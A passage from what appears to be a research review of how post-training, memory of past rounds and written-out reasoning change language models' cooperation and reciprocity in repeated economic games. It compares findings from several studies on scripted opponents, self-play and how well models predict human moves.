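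Liu and colleagues report overall cooperation rates for self-play but don't split them by what the partner had just done. Their post-trained models clearly responded to something about the longer record, but the decline in cooperation could come from harsher retaliation, slower recovery or more frequent accidental defections.

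## Models given fixed histories or scripted opponents

To keep the partner constant, researchers can either write a record of past rounds, show it to every checkpoint and ask for the next move, or have each model play a whole game against a program that follows a set rule. Both designs prevent a model from looking less cooperative than another merely because it played against copies of itself that treated it worse.

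Players A and B from the earlier example were 67 points apart in self-play, but they differ by only eight points if both see the same record ending in a defection. Eight points is the true difference between their rules. A fixed record can also include situations that self-play rarely produces, such as a betrayal after a long run of cooperation.

A fixed record attributes moves to the model that it may never have made, and the model may continue the pattern in those moves. In a game against a program, the model's past moves are its own, but a program that responds to them, such as tit-for-tat, will defect more against a frequent defector than against a cooperator, so different models again end up with different histories. A program that ignores the model's moves avoids this problem, but it's an odd partner because neither punishment nor kindness affects it.

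### Seven scripted pasts and two futures

Liu and colleagues showed fixed records to all 21 of their checkpoints, in all seven games. They wrote seven scripts:

- everybody cooperates in every round;
- nobody ever cooperates;
- only the model under test cooperates;
- only its partners cooperate;
- players in odd and even seats make opposite moves and swap every round;
- everybody cooperates for 20 rounds, and then only the model under test does;
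- nobody cooperates for 20 rounds, and then everybody does.

Each prompt included the last 2, 10 or 40 rounds of one script, or no record, for a total of 22 conditions. The model then chose a move for round 41, and the researchers sampled 20 answers to each prompt. In one version of the prompt, they told the model that the game would end after this round. In the other, they told it that there was a 99% chance of another round, that its move would be visible in later rounds, and that the goal was long-run points. Comparing the two versions therefore measures the combined effect of all three statements.

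The table gives the cooperation rate under the final-round instruction, averaged across all three stages, and the change at each stage when the game might continue. For the Traveler's Dilemma, it gives claims on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Game | Final round, all stages | Change, base | Change, SFT | Change, Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 73.7 | −0.1 | +2.5 | −3.9 |
| Common pool | 43.9 | +6.2 | +14.0 | +25.1 |
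| Donation | 61.0 | −0.8 | +5.5 | +4.4 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 78.3 | +3.6 | +2.8 | +2.8 |
| Assurance | 72.9 | +1.0 | +3.8 | +1.6 |
| Trust | 73.9 | −0.2 | +3.2 | +1.5 |
| Traveler's Dilemma (claim) | 53.2 | −8.4 | −11.4 | −17.9 |

In the public goods game, the possibility of further rounds had almost no effect on average across the stages (−0.5 points). SFT checkpoints contributed slightly more when the game might continue and Aligned checkpoints slightly less, but the lineages vary enough that both differences could be zero. Results in the donation game were similar. A self-interested player would give nothing in the last round of either game, but the models gave 74% of the time in the public goods game and 61% in the donation game. The prospect of future rounds therefore explains little of these small models' giving.

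The common-pool game is the exception, with restraint rising by 6 points at base, 14 after SFT and 25 at the Aligned checkpoint. This looks like a growing ability to take the future into account, and it is the study's best evidence that post-training makes a model more sensitive to whether a game continues. But the lineages again differ widely, and their spread implies a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 44 points for the Aligned effect. The published averages also do not show how consistently the effect grew from one stage to the next within a lineage.

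The models' restraint could also come from training text about shared resources. Most writing about fisheries and pastures concerns resources that run down, so a model trained on it might extract less whenever it expects more rounds, even when this doesn't preserve the resource. The common pool in this game never runs down, because each round's payoffs depend only on that round's extraction. Post-training could strengthen the association between future rounds and restraint without improving the model's strategic reasoning.

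In the Traveler's Dilemma, mentioning a future lowered claims at every stage, and most at the Aligned checkpoint, although it should make high, cooperative claims more attractive. The models also chose smaller numbers in the common-pool game, where a smaller number counts as cooperative because it means extracting less. General caution about the long run would explain both changes. The study doesn't test this explanation, but the possibility is another reason not to read the common-pool result as a gain in cooperativeness.

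### What the average over scripts hides

The first four scripts are enough to calculate a reciprocity gap. The model is in condition CC if everybody cooperated and in CD if only the model did. The difference between its answers in these two conditions is the conditional cooperation drop that Jung and colleagues use. The scripts where only the partners cooperated and where nobody did give p(DC) and p(DD). The model's scripted past moves are the same within each pair (CC and CD, DC and DD), so a tendency to continue their pattern cannot produce a gap.

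However, Liu and colleagues average over all 22 conditions and do not report the scripts separately. A tit-for-tat player would cooperate after three of the scripts, defect after three others, and face a mixture of moves in the alternating one. A player who flips a coin would have nearly the same average, so the published rates cannot show whether SFT or later training makes a model more or less reciprocal.

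There is probably enough data to answer this question. In the donation game, each checkpoint made 720 decisions per script under each instruction (12 payoff settings × 3 record lengths × 20 answers per prompt). That is enough to detect even the eight-point difference between A and B.

The last two scripts could also separate retaliation from slow recovery, which the self-play results don't distinguish. In the sixth, the partners play 20 good rounds and then 20 bad ones. The seventh reverses that order. A model still influenced by the early bad rounds would cooperate less after 20 bad rounds and 20 good ones than after 40 good ones, even though the recent rounds are identical. Only the 40-round versions can test this, because the model is choosing its move for round 41 and the last 2 or 10 rounds don't include the switch. In those shorter versions, the sixth script is identical to the third,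 and the seventh to the first.

The average across the three stages still shows that the post-trained models were far more willing to donate than their self-play suggests. On average, the models donated 64% of the time when the game might continue. Even if every base model had donated every time, the post-trained models would have to average at least 46% to produce that figure. In self-play with the same payoffs and 40 visible rounds, the post-trained models donated about 12% of the time.

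The obvious explanation is that the models respond to their partners' past moves. Scripted partners cooperate about half the time, whereas copies of a post-trained model seldom donate, which leaves little generosity to return. That would fit the feedback loop that Liu and colleagues propose for the memory curse. But the models also wrote a rationale before each move in self-play and gave only the move in this test, and writing out reasons may make them less generous. Running the scripts with a rationale would distinguish the two explanations.

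### Real records, shown and hidden

A second test uses records from actual play and does prompt the models for a rationale. It covers only the public goods game and only the SFT and Aligned checkpoints, with no base model for comparison.

Liu and colleagues first collected games among SFT models and games among Aligned models, in four payoff settings with three or five players. For each lineage and setting, they drew eight records from each kind of game in each of four periods, which ranged from the first 20 rounds to the second hundred. They then gave the SFT and Aligned checkpoints the same decisions in four versions, which varied whether the record was shown or hidden and whether the round was the last or had a 99% chance of being followed by another. Hiding the record removed the past moves, points and summaries but kept the rules, the player's role and the round number. Each checkpoint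 answered 32 times per record in each version.

The hidden-record rates in the table follow from the other two columns.

| Instruction | Checkpoint | Record shown | Record hidden | Effect of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% chance of another round | SFT | 41.9 | 58.2 | −16.3 |
| 99% chance of another round | Aligned | 41.4 | 63.4 | −22.0 |
| Final round | SFT | 35.8 | 51.5 | −15.7 |
| Final round | Aligned | 34.6 | 46.6 | −12.0 |

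When the game might continue, including the record in the prompt lowered contributions by about 16 points at the SFT checkpoint and 22 at the Aligned one. Both effects are clearly below zero given the spread across lineages. No partner was reacting to the model, so the drop came from the prompt rather than from feedback during play.

These figures also help explain why, in self-play, the Aligned checkpoints were more generous than the SFT checkpoints in a single decision but lost that advantage over 200 rounds. When the record is hidden and more rounds are likely, the Aligned checkpoints contribute about five points more than the SFT checkpoints. Showing the record is enough to remove this lead, even with no difference in how partners behave. When the record is hidden and the round is the last, the Aligned checkpoints contribute about five points less than the SFT checkpoints, so their generosity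 also depends on what the prompt says about the future.

In the final round, the order reverses, and showing the record produces a larger drop in the SFT checkpoint than in the Aligned checkpoint. The gap between the two effects shifts by 9.4 points on average, and five of the seven lineages shift in the same direction. The 97.5% interval includes zero, running from a 24.3-point shift in that direction to a 2.5-point shift in the other. The final-round effects are also uncertain, and for the Aligned checkpoint they vary so much across lineages that showing the record might have no effect on average.

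Liu and colleagues point out that keeping the unit in the last round always earns more, whatever happened before, so a player who cares only about earnings should ignore the record. If the average drop is real, the models were reacting to the past for some reason other than future gain. They may have been retaliating out of something like resentment, or copying the moves in the record.

This result isn't clear evidence of reciprocity, because the test pools records of every kind. A reciprocator should contribute less after seeing partners keep their units and more after seeing them contribute. A model that contributed less whatever the record contained would show the same negative average. Hiding the record also shortens the prompt considerably, which could by itself affect models of this size.

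### GPT-4 after a single defection

Earlier researchers had models play complete games against simple programs, which let them observe particular responses. All the models in the studies below were post-trained, so differences between them cannot be attributed to a training stage. Some related work uses the term "base models" in a different sense. Roberts, Moore and Fisher (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?*, use it for models without artificial random damage, which they compare with altered versions in single-round games.

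Akata and colleagues used the best-known scripted opponent, which defected against GPT-4 once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 had eight opportunities to reciprocate that cooperation but defected each time, so its p(DC) in that game was 0. After being warned that partners sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperating in the first round in which it could have known that the partner had done so, which is when tit-for-tat would resume.

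A single sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 from one end of the scale to the other. Training could not have a larger effect on this scale, so comparisons of checkpoints need identical prompts. The result also shows that GPT-4 could forgive, and that "unforgiving" described its play under one set of instructions.

Akata and colleagues swapped the order of the options, replaced the neutral labels F and J with other letters or numbers, and stated the payoffs in points, dollars or coins. GPT-4 still did not resume cooperating after a defection. When they told it in advance that the partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, so it hadn't simply failed to predict the partner's return to cooperation. They set the temperature (the randomness in sampling) to zero, which made each game close to a single fixed answer. The 0 and 1 are therefore observations from particular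 games, not estimates with known error.

### Partners who cooperate at random

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) varied the opponent's hostility instead of using a lone defection. The opponents cooperated at random with a fixed probability, from 0 to 1, regardless of what the model did. Llama 2 (70 billion parameters, chat version), Llama 3 (70 billion, instruction-following version) and GPT-3.5 each played 100 games of 100 rounds at every probability level, and saw the last ten rounds. The researchers also tested the models on the rules, past moves and running totals, and accuracy was mostly between 80% and 100%. A similar check would be useful for base models, several of which hardly reacted to payoffs in self-play.

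Against such an opponent, defection earns more in every round, and there is no one to teach or deter. A model cannot know this at the start, though, so its response still shows how it treats friendlier and less friendly partners:

- Llama 2 almost never cooperated until the partner did so more than 40% of the time. Its rate then climbed steeply, fastest when the partner cooperated in 60 to 70% of rounds.
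- GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. It cooperated 20 to 40% of the time with mostly hostile partners and fell short of full cooperation even with one who never defected.
- Llama 3 stayed below 30% with every partner who sometimes defected, and went to nearly 100% with one who never did.

In a statistical comparison with known strategies, Llama 3 came closest to grim trigger at every level of partner hostility. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also resembled grim trigger with hostile partners, but came closest to unconditional cooperation when the partner cooperated more than about 60% of the time.

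The reciprocity gap can make a grim-trigger player look unresponsive to its partner. Suppose a true grim-trigger player meets a partner who cooperates at random 90% of the time. On average the partner first defects in round ten, so the player cooperates in about ten of 100 rounds. It never cooperates right after a defection, and it cooperates only about 10% of the time after a cooperative move, because the partner has usually defected in some earlier round. Its gap is therefore about 0.10, while tit-for-tat has a gap of 1 against the same partner. A player with a gap near zero may be ignoring the partner or may still be responding to a single defection 90 rounds earlier. To tell which, researchers need the longer history or a script in which the partner defects at a known moment.

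Fontana and colleagues tried to separate such traits by scoring how often a model defected first, retaliated against an unprovoked defection, and returned to cooperation. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving and slow to retaliate when the partner defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 rarely forgave. However often the partner defected, none of the three models combined the traits that make tit-for-tat successful: never defecting first, retaliating promptly and forgiving promptly.

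To choose how many rounds to show Llama 2, Fontana and colleagues had it play an opponent who always defected. When it could see ten rounds, it learned to defect and kept doing so. When it could see the whole game, it also began to defect within five to ten rounds, but then its cooperation gradually rose, and after round 50 it always cooperated. Here a longer record raised cooperation, the reverse of the memory curse in the post-trained checkpoints. Fontana and colleagues suspect this happened because Llama 2 leans towards positive options and has difficulty using long prompts. It probably wasn't forgiveness. The length of the record did not change how Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played.

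### Tournaments with classic strategies

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in tournaments with ten hand-written strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and random play. Every agent played every other in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each of five phases, successful strategies gained copies and poor ones lost them, with the population fixed at 24 in the main tournaments. The models were given the probability that a match would end after each round, which differed between tournaments. The table gives cooperation rates for the two newer models.

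| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2 | 87.6 |
| 25% | 76.8 | 87.1 |
| 75% | 2.2 | 95.7 |

With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 50%, so Gemini's collapse in cooperation makes strategic sense and GPT-4o mini's rise does not. But both are weak evidence about reciprocity, because a match with a 75% chance of ending after each round lasts 1.33 rounds on average. Three in four decisions are therefore opening moves, made before the partner has done anything.

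The two models did not face the same partners in that tournament. GPT-4o mini's agents died out after the second phase. Gemini's grew from 2 of the 24 agents to 17 by the fourth phase, and from then on they mostly met copies of themselves. Scripted partners are supposed to prevent this problem, but selection reintroduced it. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

Matches against a single named strategy allow a clearer comparison between models. In the tournaments with a 10% chance of ending, Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated 61% of the time against win-stay, lose-shift, and the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 79% of the time. Win-stay, lose-shift is a program that repeats its move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after 0 or 1. Against grim trigger, the two models' rates were 68% and 70%. Whatever changed between the versions affected play against win-stay, lose-shift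 far more than play against grim trigger, which an overall cooperation rate would hide.

The scores from these matches are less trustworthy. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 37.65 points a match against win-stay, lose-shift, and no player can earn more than 3 points a round plus a bonus of 2 from that program. Its 20 matches must therefore have averaged about 12 rounds instead of the expected 9.6, so part of the improvement in its score was luck.

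Payne and Alloui-Cros also calculate p(CC), p(CD), p(DC) and p(DD) for each model and plot them as a "strategic fingerprint". Gemini retaliated more often and was more likely to exploit a cooperative partner, while the OpenAI models cooperated more often in all four situations. Claude 3 Haiku, which played only in a tournament made up mostly of language models, was the most likely to resume cooperation after either exploiting its partner or being exploited. This is the right kind of measurement for comparing training stages, because applying it to a base model and its descendants against fixed scripts would give the figures that the averages in the checkpoint study leave out.

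Rotating partners also tests whether cooperation is reciprocal. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told models with a memory of earlier rounds that their opponent would change each round. A model therefore could not punish the player who had defected against it or be repaid by the player it had helped. People in the matching human experiments cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several open models cooperated more than 80% of the time. Cooperation at that rate is hard to explain as reciprocity towards a particular partner.

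## How well base and post-trained models predict human moves

Real people's games can also serve as fixed histories. A researcher shows a model the record of a game up to a certain round, then compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible next moves with the move the person made. Shapira and colleagues tested their 120 pairs of base and post-trained models this way on 10,050 human decisions. When the players already had a history together, the base model usually predicted the person's move better than its post-trained counterpart did.

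Their explanation is that post-training favours behaviour people approve of over how people actually behave, which includes retaliating. This seems to conflict with the self-play results, in which post-trained models cooperated less than their base models.

### From next-token probabilities to a forecast

The decisions come from four kinds of game. In bargaining (1,788 decisions), two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value with delay, and the human accepts or rejects. In persuasion (3,180), a seller recommends a product in each of 20 rounds and the human decides whether to buy. In negotiation (1,182), a buyer and a seller exchange price offers for one item. The fourth kind, which Shapira and colleagues call matrix games, accounts for the other 3,900 decisions. These come from Akata and colleagues' experiments, in which 195 people played ten rounds of the prisoner's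 dilemma and ten of the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. In all four kinds, people played against language models or against moves computed beforehand from GPT-4, though no player knew this for certain.

Each prompt gives the rules, the person's role and the record so far, and stops where the decision should come. Shapira and colleagues take the probability the model assigns to each permitted answer as the next token, without generating any text, and rescale these probabilities to sum to one. If "accept" has a probability of 0.45 and "reject" 0.30, the forecast of acceptance is 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%.

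Each model's score is the correlation between its forecasts and the decisions, coded as 1 for accepting, buying or cooperating and 0 otherwise. The model with the higher correlation wins the comparison. Even a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each choice would score well below 1, because single choices are partly unpredictable. For example, if people cooperate 70% of the time after a partner cooperates and 30% after a defection, and the two situations are equally common, that forecaster would reach a correlation of only 0.4. In the matrix games, the base model Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.51 and its post-trained version 0.34.

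### Base models win once there is a history

With 120 pairs and four kinds of game, there are 480 possible comparisons. Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted answers, because rescaling a small share of the probability is unreliable. They also dropped pairs in which both models had a correlation below 0.3. These exclusions left 235 comparisons.

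| Game | Base wins to post-trained wins, with filters | Without filters |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 to 4 | 100 to 20 |
| Persuasion | 32 to 4 | 87 to 33 |
| Negotiation | 25 to 1 | 94 to 26 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 to 13 | 99 to 21 |
| Total | 213 to 22 | 380 to 100 |

The filters raise the ratio from about 4 to 1 to almost 10 to 1, but the base models win clearly either way.

The base models still predicted human moves better when both kinds of model received the same prompt format. Each model normally received the format it was built for, which could have favoured the base models. Base models received plain text, and post-trained models received a chat template (the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's). The base models won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template, which the base models had never been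 trained on.

Wording made little difference either. The model takes the person's place in the standard prompt and predicts what a participant decided in one variant. Other variants include instructions to be selfish, to value fairness or to follow its gut feeling. Across ten wordings in bargaining and negotiation, the base models predicted human moves better than the post-trained models in 959 of 1,003 comparisons. They won 100 to 6 with the selfish instruction and 98 to 4 with the fair one, so adding such an instruction doesn't undo whatever post-training changed.

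Base models were also sensitive to prompt format. When the prompt had a looser ending, such as "Answer:", the share of their probability on permitted answers fell from about 90% to below 10%. They show their knowledge of human play only when the prompt is in a suitable format, which is a reason for caution about base models in any game experiment.

Counting wins also hides how much the two models differ. In bargaining, the base model's median advantage in correlation was 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. In the matrix games, the corresponding advantages were only 0.04 and 0.11. The matrix games, which had the smallest margin, include the prisoner's dilemma, the most direct test of reciprocity here.

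The 235 comparisons are also less independent than the reported significance (p < 10⁻⁴⁰) implies. Qwen models supply 97 of them, and some models appear in two pairs. For example, CodeLlama's 7B Instruct model is matched with both a general base model and one specialised in Python, which cannot both be its direct parent. Still, the base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest model families, so their advantage does not depend on one developer's models.

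### Post-trained models do better before a history exists

The advantage reverses at the start of a game. The table splits the wins by round, with the base models' wins first.

| Game | Opening | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 to 61 (round 1) | 82 to 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 to 39 (round 1) | 56 to 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 to 30 (round 1) | 31 to 8 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 12 to 20 (rounds 1–3) | 93 to 23 (rounds 4–7), 92 to 27 (rounds 8–10) |

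Bargaining is the only game in which the opening result is too lopsided to attribute to chance. In the other three games, the safer reading is that the base models had no advantage yet. The prisoner's dilemma figure rests on especially little data, because 88 of the 120 pairs failed the filters in the first three rounds.

Shapira and colleagues looked for the same reversal in decisions with no history. Post-trained models predicted human choices better than base models in 57 of 71 comparisons on a dataset of about 93,000 choices in 2,416 one-shot games. They also did better in 62 of 90 comparisons on 1,001 choices between pairs of lotteries, which involve no other player. These results count against the idea that post-training simply damages a model's ability to predict people.

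The lottery result is more reliable than the one for one-shot games. In the appendix, every model's correlation with human choices in the one-shot games is close to zero, and none exceeds 0.2. No pair should therefore have passed the 0.3 filter, yet 71 did. Either the appendix correlations or the filtering must differ from the paper's description, so the 57 to 14 count needs checking before it is used to support strong conclusions.

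*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate groups of people, suggests another explanation for the reversal. In its tests, base models did better on questions where people's answers varied widely, and instruction-tuned models did better where people mostly agreed. People may agree more about a lottery or an opening offer than about what to do after a bad round. If so, the reversal could be due to how much people differ, and history would matter only because it makes them differ more.

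The persuasion games give some circumstantial evidence that the partner's conduct matters. The base models won 29 to 2 when the seller knew the quality of the product, and could therefore lie about it, but 32 to 14 when the seller didn't know. A buyer has more reason to hold a bad recommendation against a seller who knew the product was bad.

A model can predict moves in a long game without representing reciprocity. People often repeat their last move, and the record includes the person's own past moves as well as the partner's, so a model that expects repetition would get many decisions right. Shapira and colleagues leave open which feature of repeated play gives base models their advantage. Splitting the prisoner's dilemma forecasts by the previous round's outcome (CC, CD, DC or DD) would show whether the models predict how people respond to their partners or only that people repeat themselves.

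### How preference training could suppress retaliation

The proposed mechanism comes from the mathematics of RLHF. Besides rewarding high scores, training usually penalises a model for drifting from the model it started as. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best trade-off between the two is

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β),

where π₀(x) is the starting model's probability of response x, r(x) is the reward, and π*(x) is the probability after ideal training. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to sum to one. Training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

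Suppose that after a partner's defection, the starting model retaliates with probability 60% and cooperates with probability 40%. Let the reward for cooperating be higher by 1, and let β be 0.5. Cooperation gains a factor of exp(1 / 0.5) = exp(2), or about 7.4, relative to retaliation, so the new probability of retaliating is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 7.4) ≈ 17%.

Retaliation would fall only to 36% with a stronger penalty (β = 1), but to 3% with a weaker one (β = 0.25). A modest preference among raters can therefore nearly eliminate a response to which the starting model assigned a probability above 50%.

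The same bonus also makes the model more likely to cooperate after cooperation. If the starting model cooperated 80% of the time after cooperation and 40% after defection, the bonus would raise these rates to 97% and 83%. The reciprocity gap would shrink from 0.40 to 0.14 because both rates move closer to 100%, even though raters never penalised reciprocity as such.

Shapira and colleagues infer this mechanism but did not test it. They didn't measure rewards or report how often the models expected people to cooperate, so we don't know whether the post-trained models actually predicted more cooperation. A direct test would compare the odds of cooperation that the two models in each pair predict from the same record. If the bonus is fixed, the odds should rise by the same factor whatever the partner had just done.

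A fixed bonus also does not easily explain how badly some post-trained models did. It raises every forecast of cooperation without changing their order, so a model that predicted more acceptance of good offers than of bad ones would still do so. It should therefore seldom turn a positive correlation negative, but in bargaining, Llama 3 8B's correlation fell from 0.45 as a base model to −0.22 after post-training. If rewards are responsible, they must favour different answers in different situations.

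The formula also doesn't connect base models directly to finished ones. Developers normally start RLHF from a checkpoint that has already had SFT, so π₀ is the SFT model, and the formula doesn't describe SFT, which uses no reward. The 120 pairs have no separate SFT checkpoint, and at least one "aligned" model, DeepSeekMath's Instruct version, is the release that Liu and colleagues class as SFT. The comparison therefore measures post-training as a whole, which may or may not include the RLHF step that the formula describes.

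### A wider test across psychology

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about human behaviour in general. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of complete experimental sessions from 208,021 participants, with almost 26 million responses. The tasks include recognising words, gambling, learning from rewards and playing economic games. The researchers evaluated models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families on participants set aside for testing.

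The models were scored by log-likelihood, which is based on the probability a model gave to each response that a person actually made. The penalty for each response is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a model is penalized heavily if it gave the actual response a probability near zero. Unlike a correlation, this score depends on how high the predicted probabilities are as well as on their order. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, had an average penalty of 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21% per response.

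The base model predicted human moves better than its post-trained counterpart in almost every comparison. The table shows the average disadvantage of post-trained models as Cohen's d, a difference divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small.

| Type of post-training | Disadvantage against the base model (d) |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.11 |
| Reasoning | 0.14 |
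| Processing images | 0.07 |

These effects are consistent but small. They cannot be attributed separately to SFT or preference training, because "instruction-tuned" here covers any model trained to follow users' requests.

The disadvantage has grown over time. For instruction-following Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people. The developers changed many things between generations, so we can't tell what caused the increase, but it suggests that the effect is not just a result of early, crude post-training.

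Binz and colleagues considered whether post-trained models are merely more certain of their answers. Extra certainty would worsen the log-likelihood, but each model's most likely answer would stay the same and match human choices just as often. The post-trained models' most likely answers also matched fewer human choices. This result fits reward tilting better than simple overconfidence, because tilting can change which answer is most likely, as it did when retaliation fell from 60% to 17%.

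In the study, post-training made prediction worse in every domain, most of all in reasoning and psycholinguistics. The study is less informative about reciprocity than its size suggests, because it treats economic games as a single domain. That domain pools the repeated games from Akata and colleagues with the one-shot games that Shapira and colleagues also used. Shapira and colleagues report that post-training hurts prediction in the repeated games and helps in the one-shot games, so an average over both doesn't measure how well a model predicts retaliation.

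Post-training can also make models better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on transcripts from an earlier, smaller version of the dataset. Centaur predicted people better on kinds of task it had not seen in training, with an average effect of 0.28. The content of the training examples matters, and ordinary examples of a helpful assistant contain little about how people treat someone who has cheated them.

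### A good predictor need not play like a person

Base models evidently learn from pretraining text how people's choices depend on what has happened in a game, probably including when people retaliate and return favours. This doesn't mean a base model will play that way itself.

Some models appear in both studies of games, and their results suggest that post-training can change how a model plays without much changing how well it predicts human moves, and vice versa. SmolLM2's base model and its final version predict human moves in the matrix games about equally well, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.33, but in self-play the base model almost always donated and the final version almost never did. OLMo 3's correlation drops from 0.39 to −0.08 after post-training, though it hardly ever donated at either stage. (Shapira and colleagues used a later OLMo release than the self-play study did.) The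 games differ, but these patterns suggest that good prediction doesn't imply human-like play.

Part of the explanation is that a correlation doesn't measure the overall level of cooperation. Suppose people cooperate 70% of the time after their partner cooperates and 30% after their partner defects. A model that forecasts 99% and 97% gets the same correlation as one that forecasts 70% and 30%, because both forecasts are higher after cooperation. If the first model cooperated at the rates it forecasts, it would almost never retaliate.

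The history in the prompt also differs. In the prediction test, every earlier move by "the player" was made by a real person, so a base model can continue an existing human pattern. In self-play, the model's own first moves set the pattern. If it begins by choosing the first option every time, the record soon looks like that of a player who always does so, and a good text predictor will continue the same way.

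The results also depend on how experimenters turn probabilities into moves. Liu and colleagues sampled with a temperature of 0.7, which exaggerates the model's preferences, and a top-p setting of 0.8, which discards the less likely tokens once the likelier ones hold 80% of the probability. Under these settings, a model choosing between two labels always picks one whose original probability was about 73% or more. A model with a 60% probability of retaliating would retaliate 64% of the time, and one with a 17% probability never would. SmolLM2's near-total cooperation as a base model could therefore come from a fairly mild preference for one label. Shapira and colleagues read the probabilities directly, so their test doesn't have this cutoff.

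### Approved conduct and equilibrium play

If post-training rewards cooperation, post-trained models should cooperate more with copies of themselves. By the formula for two copies, the player whose probabilities rose from 80% and 40% to 97% and 83% would cooperate 96% of the time, up from 67%. But in Liu and colleagues' self-play, average cooperation fell.

Some of this conflict arises because Shapira and colleagues use the word "normative" in two ways. They use it for responses that raters approve of, which they describe as cooperative and fair, and for choices near a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, these two standards require opposite moves, because the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

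They measured the second standard, but not whether the forecasts moved towards what raters approve of. In the one-shot games, the post-trained models' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.41 with equilibrium play, against 0.28 for the base models. If post-training mainly teaches textbook solutions, we would expect less cooperation in a single round. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models always defect in one-shot dilemmas, which fits this explanation. Fontana and colleagues found that older chat models readily forgave mostly friendly partners, which better fits training towards what raters approve of. Which standard has more influence may therefore vary with the model and its training.

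A model can become worse at predicting human moves whether its reciprocity rises or falls. In the table, the people and three hypothetical models each follow a simple rule. The last column gives the average log-likelihood penalty for using each rule to predict the people's moves, assuming the partner cooperates and defects equally often.

| Player | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Reciprocity gap | Self-play rate | Prediction penalty |
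|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 30% | 0.40 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Starting model | 80% | 40% | 0.40 | 67% | 0.64 |
| More forgiving model | 97% | 83% | 0.14 | 96% | 1.18 |
| Stricter model | 85% | 5% | 0.80 | 25% | 0.81 |

Both changed models predict people's moves worse than the starting model does. One is now so forgiving that it barely reacts to a defection, while the other reciprocates twice as strongly as people do and cooperates far less with copies of itself. Poor prediction of human moves therefore doesn't show that post-training weakened a model's reciprocity, since it could equally have made that reciprocity harsher than people's.

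The tasks also have different goals, and Liu and colleagues class predicting human choices as separate from the cooperation they measure. Their prompt sets long-run points as the goal, while the prediction test scores a model on how well it matches a person who may have cared about fairness or revenge. The human games were also much shorter than the self-play games, so small differences had less time to build up.

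Another difference is that models write a rationale in self-play, which may make them less generous, while their forecasts come from a single next token with no rationale. Running the prediction test with and without a rationale would show whether it affects the forecasts.

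## Reasoning models compared with conventional models

To study whether reasoning makes models less cooperative, researchers have mostly compared finished reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, with finished conventional models, such as GPT-4o. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, while conventional models usually answer straight away. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) reports that the reasoning model gave less in all five pairs tested. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that every reasoning model contributed less on average than every conventional one in a repeated public goods game. These results are strong evidence that the reasoning models tested cooperated less, but much weaker evidence about reciprocity, and the gap is far less clear in newer models.

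### Making GPT-4o reason before it chooses

In one experiment, Li and Shirado changed only the prompt. GPT-4o played a public goods game with three other players, and each of the four had 100 points and could contribute all or none. The pool doubled and the players shared it equally, so a contributor got back 50 of its own 100 points. GPT-4o made one decision in each of 100 trials per condition.

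When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96% of trials. The researchers then had it write a set number of reasoning steps before answering, and asked again whenever it wrote the wrong number. The cooperation rate fell by about 60% with five or six steps, and was 33% with fifteen. In a separate condition, they told GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer, consider the outcomes and answer again. This reduced the rate by 57.7%, to about 40%.

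The experiment shows that a conventional model becomes less generous when it writes out reasons, and that most of the change comes within the first few steps. The weights were the same in every condition, so differences in training cannot explain these drops, and the experiment cannot show what reasoning training does.

One five-step answer suggests how this happens. GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked through the consequences of cooperating and of defecting, compared them, and ended by accounting for uncertainty and maximising self-interest. The prompt had not told it to maximise its own points. GPT-4o added that goal, perhaps because a list of numbered steps looks like the solution to an economics exercise.

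The reflection result is harder to interpret. Asking a model to reconsider hints that its first answer was wrong, and because GPT-4o initially cooperated almost every time, switching answers would lower its cooperation rate. A model that picked its second answer at random would cooperate 50% of the time, which is not far from the observed figure. Repeating the test on a model that starts by defecting would show whether reflection reduces cooperation or just makes models switch answers.

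### Less giving in every pair

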